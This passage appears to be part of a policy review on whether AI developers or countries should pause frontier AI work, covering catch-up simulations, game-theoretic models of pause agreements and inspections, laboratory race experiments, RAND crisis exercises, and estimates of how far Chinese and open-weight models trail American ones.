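Here u is how much of the follower's progress came from diffusion, relative to its own research, when the leader stopped. To compare T* with the lead, suppose the follower had been keeping pace until then. It was covering a + δG each month, so its lag was G/(a + δG) months. Dividing T* by this gives

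T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If u is close to zero, the ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at first, the ratio is about 2, and the same follower needs 12 months. Its progress slows because there is less and less left to copy. If the starting gap is 100 units, the follower closes 69 of them in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six.

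Faster diffusion always helps a given follower catch up sooner. But if two followers are equally far behind and moving equally fast, the one that depends more on the leader will take longer to catch up once the leader stops.

Gan took the 12-month figure as an input from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated that China was 4 to 8 months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The paper attributes the slow catch-up to Chinese developers making much of their progress by using American algorithms and training on the output of American models. Gan worked backward from these estimates to find u. With a four-month lead, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress, and with an eight-month lead, 58 percent. The calculation therefore shows how much a follower must depend on the leader for the one-year estimate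 to be right. Measurements of the gaps between real developers, discussed later, can check the lead more directly than the dependence.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it, because diffusion disappears as the gap closes. With u at 3.9, the follower's own research is about a fifth of its total speed, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of its old pace and stay ahead. In Gan's fuller simulation, where research speeds up as AI improves, the leader needs to keep about 0.86 percent of its compute on research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. It would stay ahead only barely, and the shrinking gap would leave it less and less time to react if something went wrong.

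Governments can lengthen catch-up time by slowing either the follower's own research or diffusion. In the example with a six-month lead, cutting either by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. Larger cuts in the simulation somewhat favor secrecy. Halving diffusion extends catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. This fits Grace's point that withholding research and restricting chips slow followers more than leaders, but the gains range from weeks to a few months.

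### What a pause does to the risk

Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Every month with a dangerous model in use adds some risk of catastrophe, and so does every step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it at the normal rate removes almost two thirds of the danger at any later capability level. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. When the leader pauses, it moves its research compute to safety.

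If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, it falls to 29 percent. If both pause for 12 months, it is 27 percent, and if both pause for 24 months, 7 percent.

Surprisingly, a unilateral pause does almost as well as a mutual one of the same length. One reason is that the leader reaches the dangerous levels first, so its own AI accounts for 67 of the 80 points in the race. Another is that the leader still finishes first. The follower catches up just as the pause ends, but then it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace, so the leader pulls ahead again. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. A leader pausing alone falls behind after 12 months.

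All four numbers depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other program from causing a catastrophe. Gan tests this assumption, a strong form of premise 4, by dropping it. If both programs have to run to completion, the follower's AI is still dangerous after the leader finishes, and the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7. The table gives the results for this and several other policies.

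| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader keeps research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Leader works under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
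| Leader's researchers may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the second column, being first matters much less, but a unilateral pause also lowers the risk much less. Making the follower safer does help. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the leader's 12-month pause would bring the risk down to 62 percent instead of 94. If the follower kept its own slower program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. So a leader that doubts finishing first will end the danger has a good reason to publish its safety research.

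These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project chose an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk at full speed "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard alignment is. Gan uses 75 percent as the risk from the leader alone, and the racing follower brings the total to 80 percent.

The simulation also assumes the benefit of waiting. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would achieve the same. The simulation therefore can't test premise 5, that the safety gained in a pause doesn't make up for the lost lead, because it takes for granted that a year of safety work greatly reduces risk. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless would get the opposite answer from the same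 equations, because a delay would then only add months of exposure to dangerous models. The result depends heavily on the safety work, since an equally long pause in which the leader gives its compute to customers leaves a risk of 71 percent.

The case for pausing alone is also strongest when the leader has a clear lead. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan applies the same scenario to three equally advanced labs competing for a commercial prize. When one of them almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three to the same near-stop would reduce the risk to 6 percent. One lab's near-stop therefore achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would, mainly because the other two labs create two thirds of the risk.

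This is some evidence on premise 1, that a pause binds only careful developers. The other two labs slow down even though nobody makes them, like the rival in the example based on Armstrong and colleagues. But if the prize is small compared with what each lab would have without it, Gan finds that a slight slowdown by one lab makes its rivals speed up. Labs also tend to race more when there are more of them. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into research, and with four, each puts in as much as it can.

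### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Two rows in the table support the objection to slowing down. A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader whenever the danger would otherwise exceed a limit. A lag on research models limits the leader's researchers to AI from a fixed number of months earlier. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

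The leader keeps its lead under both rules, but they slow it most in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only three months at full speed and accounts for three quarters of the danger in the scenario. The follower therefore has time to reach nearly the same level with less safety knowledge. Two very dangerous programs then exist for a while, whereas otherwise the leader would have finished and ended the danger. The follower's share of the risk rises from 13 points to 47 under the ceiling and to 36 under the lag. Holding research at 5 percent of compute throughout spreads the delay more evenly, and the risk falls to 41 percent.

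This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed both rules and considers a risk ceiling the best of its options because time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI can help with safety research. But it would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, which Gan's version doesn't do. It also recognizes that slowing down earlier may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the latest models.

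The harm also depends on the danger ending once the first program finishes. If both programs run to completion, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 percent and the lag lowers it from 99 to 97 percent. A critic who cites the harm as an argument against domestic rules must therefore accept that the leader's victory would make everyone safe.

### Why a mutual pause runs out of time

In Gan's model of an agreement, two countries both do much better by pausing than by racing, but each could do better still by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances without being caught while the other keeps waiting, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever the other does.

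Inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, both countries race and the cheating country gets only 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

Inspectors have to find a secret program before it catches up with the stopped leader. A program that the follower starts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a program that starts a year later needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors then have to search harder to keep the same 32 percent chance of finding it in time, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At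 Gan's assumed cost, this budget is enough as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9 it needs less than that, so the agreement no longer holds, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. At half the cost of inspections, the pause remains supportable until month 31.8, and at double the cost it can't begin. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date is month 10.9. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original cost no agreement would work. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the date to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper inspections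 or some limit on new chips.

An agreement can fail if the danger is too high or too low. The agreement model uses milder risks than the simulation, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when both countries race. With the simulation's 80 percent, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that a country would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheat, so its threat to resume racing doesn't deter cheating. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a pause is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately.

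Gan has no evidence of how much countries would value these outcomes and doesn't claim to. Cheating also may not be worth much. In the simulation, a follower that cheats through a whole 36-month pause overtakes the stopped leader but finishes second after the leader restarts. Overtaking the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

Inspections also change how useful it is for rivals to know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safer when they knew less about each other, but acknowledged that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan cites, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. So although secrecy may help rivals who will never make a deal, those who want one need to be able to see what the other is doing.

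### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to show that whether the AI race is one depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI, which is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

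If the other country develops normally, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c, the harm the danger does to each country. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a coordination game if c is 3.

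In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost c. The other country can't make anyone safer by holding back, which they list among the limitations of their model. In Gan's simulation, each country adds its own danger, so a pause by the leader alone can do so much good. The RAND model is therefore a poor test of unilateral restraint, but it is useful for judging whether a mutual agreement would be stable.

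In a repeated version of the model, the two countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if normal development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. This suggests an agreement would be hardest to keep when AGI seems close, which is the weak point of Alexander's Plan C. Cooperation also works only if each country can check on the other.

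A philosophy teacher's post on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk of losing control must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. Winning with an AI that stays under control has a payoff of W, and losing control of it has a payoff of −D. A side that builds alone loses control with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D), which makes a mutual pause stable because neither side gains by breaking it. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

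The post was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50 percent. Ash's number is right only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that no treaty would be stable, because a country could break out so easily and gain so much. The formula shows why a country that fears disaster enough wouldn't be tempted to break out, but it doesn't resolve the fear that the other side might see the risk differently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

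Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race a trust dilemma, in which both sides would cooperate if each trusted the other to do the same. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think racing is self-defeating, but they start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a series of race models could create conditions for cooperation.

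### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument in more detail. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a winner that paused has no such risk. However, pausing lowers a player's chance of winning.

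Four quantities determine what the countries do. The capability gap and the technological uncertainty σ together set each side's chance of winning. When σ is small, even a small advantage almost guarantees victory. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm C from losing control falls on both countries and is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. C can be greater than 1, so a country may consider a catastrophe far worse than defeat.

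For two equally capable countries, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C at which a mutual pause is stable | C at which a country pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if they consider a loss of control less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds because there is less to gain by cutting corners. Moderate uncertainty also lowers them because a country that cuts corners is less sure to win. With lower thresholds, a mutual pause can become stable even if the countries fear AI no more than before.

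When the countries are unequal, there is a fourth possibility, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. Ackman warned about this situation. With W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 2 and a capability gap of 0.3, the frontrunner has a 95 percent chance of winning if both race. It does better by pausing, even though the laggard won't. Its chance of losing rises from 5 to 18 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15 percent to less than 3, because a catastrophe can then happen only if the laggard wins.

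Part of this improvement comes from the assumption that a pause makes the frontrunner's AI completely safe, which contradicts premise 5. If the pause slowed the frontrunner just as much but removed only half of its risk, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 9 percent, still well below 15 percent. The model also leaves out premise 3. It assumes a racing laggard is exactly as dangerous as a racing frontrunner, so the worst a useless pause can do is give the laggard the prize. If the laggard were much more careless, a pause could raise the risk.

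Roussel and colleagues also assume premise 4, since the race in their model ends when one country succeeds, and they let each country choose only once. They cite expert warnings, polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control has risen since 2023, which they argue brings a stable moratorium closer. But their thresholds depend on what governments believe, and a government can set up a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse than a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

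## Laboratory games that imitate a race

Armstrong and colleagues, like most modelers of AI races, assume that each side works out its best move and makes it. Real people often don't, so some experimenters study how paid volunteers behave when they race each other in a game.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each play a company racing the other to develop a technology. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute.

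### Safe and Unsafe steps

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. A player who chooses it against a Safe rival gets 2.4 points and the rival gets 0.6. If both choose Unsafe, each gets 2, and if both choose Safe, each gets 1. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, each gets 50.

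Unsafe choices can also cause a setback, which wipes out everything the winner earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players each face their own risk, but a player who loses the race faces none.

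Suppose Thandi and Marek play under the 60 percent cap. In round 1 Thandi chooses Safe and Marek chooses Unsafe, so he is half a step ahead. If both now choose Safe until the race ends after round 5, Thandi finishes with 4.6 points, or about 9 pence, and Marek finishes with 106.4 points and only a 12 percent chance of losing them. To avoid this, Thandi chooses Unsafe in round 2, while Marek goes back to Safe. They are now level, but Marek fears she will take another risk. Both choose Unsafe in rounds 3, 4 and 5, and the race ends in a tie. Each has 59 points and a 48 percent chance of losing them, so each gets about 31 points on average. If both had chosen Safe throughout, each would have had 55 points for certain.

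### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how they would play. They measured this attitude by having everyone pick one of six coin-flip gambles.

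Neither prediction held up. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The first result is surprising because reckless play earns much less under the higher cap. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 points each under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap. Two who always choose Safe get 59 each under either cap.

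People did choose Unsafe more often under the 10 percent cap, at 64 percent. But the researchers added that group after the first results did not fit their model, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in Unsafe choices is significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in regressions that account for nationality, age and sex.

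### What the opponent did, and who was ahead

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made after the first round. Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

People chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, which was the clearest pattern. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

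People who were ahead also tended to choose Unsafe less often than people who were behind. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step ahead (p = 0.048), so a one-step lead would lower the same person's chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 percent. One step is a large lead in this game, since building it takes two rounds of choosing Unsafe while the rival chooses Safe.

The effect of being ahead depends a lot on how the researchers calculate it. In the table, a positive number means more Unsafe choices.

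| Regression | Opponent chose Unsafe last round | Each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor counted separately | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Factors allowed to interact | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| The same, with the player's first-round choice added | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| The preregistered type of regression | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

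The effect of position is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one version of the regression, and barely so. In the simplest version, it has the opposite sign. Even in the fullest version, the coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking.

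One reason for the confusion is that a player in this game can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Players who prefer Unsafe therefore end up in the lead and keep choosing it, which can hide any increase in caution that comes from being ahead. Adding the first-round choice to the regression partly corrects for this.

The effect of the opponent's last move is more robust than the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title is about. However, the opponent's effect is less than half as large in the preregistered type of regression. That regression gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, so it attributes to the pair some of what the other regressions attribute to the opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these numbers isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the match.

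Evidence from outside the laboratory gives little support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* looked at professional teams that entered the last stage of a contest ahead or behind. The data did not support the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would gamble more because they had nothing to lose.

### If the leader slows down

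Players who choose Safe still advance at two thirds of the Unsafe speed, so a leader who switches to Safe slows down without stopping. What happens next can be interpreted in two ways.

The hopeful possibility is that the follower becomes less desperate. When the leader chooses Safe, the follower sees that move and has half a step less to make up than if the leader had chosen Unsafe again. Taken at face value, the fullest regression implies that the Safe move cuts the follower's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 45 percent, and the smaller gap cuts them by about another 14 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' model has a similar implication. If developers behave this way, premise 1 is too pessimistic, because a careful developer's restraint would influence rivals even though it doesn't bind them.

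The other reading is that the follower overtakes the leader, who then loses the whole prize. Followers who choose Unsafe less often still choose it sometimes, and a follower one step behind who keeps choosing it against a Safe leader draws level in two rounds and leads after three. Fernández Domingos and Han's own model of the game gives this worry some support, because always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium strategy in it. A rival can choose Unsafe once, go back to Safe, and win by half a step at very little risk.

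Under the 90 percent cap, the best strategy in the model is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. This is fairly close to Irving's proposal that a lab should stop training and resume if nobody follows. It keeps most of the benefit of the hopeful reading without letting a reckless rival keep pulling ahead.

Copying the opponent does well partly for a reason that wouldn't apply to AI. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who copies stays half a step behind and loses, but only the winner risks a setback. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, its more careful rival would suffer as well. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when someone else's carelessness can ruin them. They might race harder to keep the reckless player from finishing first, or try harder to make a deal.

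The players were also anonymous strangers who could not talk, sign an agreement or send inspectors, and they had no reputation to protect. Companies and governments can do all of these things, have reputations to protect, and deal with the same few rivals for years. They also have much more to lose, since a company could go bankrupt and a government could lose a war. With only £2 at stake, a volunteer may choose Unsafe just to see what happens. In a company, a decision like this would also involve a board, investors and safety staff, who may disagree with one another.

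The game is an especially poor test of Ackman's prediction, which concerns a careful leader and a reckless follower. No player starts with more talent or more chips, and whoever is ahead has always taken more risks so far, so the game never has a careful leader.

### Races with a head start

Experiments on patent races give some players a head start, but they leave out safety. Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 two-player races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points of knowledge, and two points cost four times as much as one. The first to reach 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. If both players invested in the same round, each gained an extra point from the other's research, a simple form of diffusion.

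Players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Followers two points behind made the largest possible investment 61 percent of the time. At four points behind, they did so only 31 percent of the time and invested nothing 53 percent of the time. Followers five or more points behind had nearly always given up.

This could be bad news for a leader thinking of stopping, because a rival who has lost hope might start trying again once the gap closes to two points. But Kassab and Xie never told a leader to stop, and the pattern is partly circular, since a player who stops investing soon falls far behind. Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's research. A leader that stopped would no longer provide those gains, much as Gan's follower runs out of things to copy. This finding is partly circular too, because the extra point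 came only when both players were already investing.

Results also vary between designs. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, leaders invested more than followers, but in Zizzo's earlier patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close behind. Players in Zizzo's experiment could not be sure how much progress an investment would bring, as in AI research.

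A 2005 experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarize, is more relevant to agreements. Silipo let players cooperate on research instead of competing. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This is a bad sign for Alexander's Plan C, in which leading companies race first and agree to pause just before the dangerous stage. It is only a mild one because the players were competing for a prize and had no catastrophe to fear at the finish.

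### Officials in a simulated crisis

Role-play exercises have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to laboratory games. The players can include people who might really advise a government, and they argue about a realistic crisis. But nobody can work out the correct move or count thousands of decisions. RAND, which published Abraham and colleagues' model, runs two-hour exercises about the arrival of AGI. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND has now run hundreds, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI games.

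*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race with China. Participants advise the president in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support, saying it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI.

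Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

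The same news led some people toward racing and others toward a deal, depending largely on whether they accepted premise 4, that arriving first decides the outcome. The exercise can't show that these beliefs caused the recommendations, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and people who already distrust China may be quicker to believe that second place is worthless. Still, the results suggest that an official who hears that a rival is racing won't automatically want to race too.

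Participants also had to decide whether to believe the reports. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to get much better at judging AI developers' progress at home and abroad.

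## How far behind the other developers are, and how careful

The advisers in RAND's exercises wanted a better idea of how far along other developers were. Researchers and government testers now publish estimates, most of which put the followers two to ten months behind the leading American companies. These estimates usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. The comparison is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It misses any strong Chinese model whose weights are private.

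### Estimates in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

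Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model. Moonshot had already released the model without its weights in October, and counting from that release, the gap was less than two months.

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind.

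CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so it solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. It then sets the scale so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, which means that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

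The two models scored 100 and 97 percent on a mathematics contest, but 78 and 44 percent on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. A developer can prepare for a public test, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in its training data, and it can choose which results to report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

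The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that an earlier Moonshot model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking of models by how well they build the visible parts of websites. Days later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered the same model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The cyberattack result matters much more to someone worried about AI agents taking over the internet.

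Three other groups have estimated the gap in their own ways. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a general index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete. For hacking alone, there are estimates from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

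| Estimate | What it compares with the best closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models on a general index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models by length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
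| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, partly on private tests | 8 months |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 8 months and Gan's assumed six-month lag both fit these results well. The hacking gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it narrowed in early 2026. It has roughly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that Moonshot's newest model performs about as well as one that Anthropic released in June.

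The leading American companies are probably closer to each other than to anyone else. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came at almost the same time in spring 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If either company had paused that spring, the other might have passed it within weeks.

### Unreleased models

All these estimates use models that testers can access, and Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in July. The American company is six months ahead, although the releases are only three months apart.

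A pause would stop work inside companies, so premise 2 depends on the real lead, including unreleased models. Outsiders can't measure that lead, but it is probably longer than publicly available models suggest, because American companies have held back or restricted some of their strongest models. It could also be shorter, if a Chinese developer has a better model than those it has released.

### Why China is further behind in compute

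China looks much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power its buildings can use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips are probably inside. They concluded that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

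Comparing the largest sites doesn't show how much compute each country has. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia across all its products, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The gap in data center power is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. The power figures include data centers that have little to do with AI, but they suggest that China is short of good chips rather than buildings or electricity.

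To convert a compute gap into months, one has to assume how quickly developers learn to do more with the same chips. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be about 2.4 years behind. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they must be making up for most of the shortage. They could rent chips abroad or devote a larger share of their chips to research rather than to serving customers, and they can also copy the leader.

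### How copying shortens the gap

The most discussed kind of copying is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to distill leading American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

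tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it probably contributes a lot and is fairly easy to prevent.

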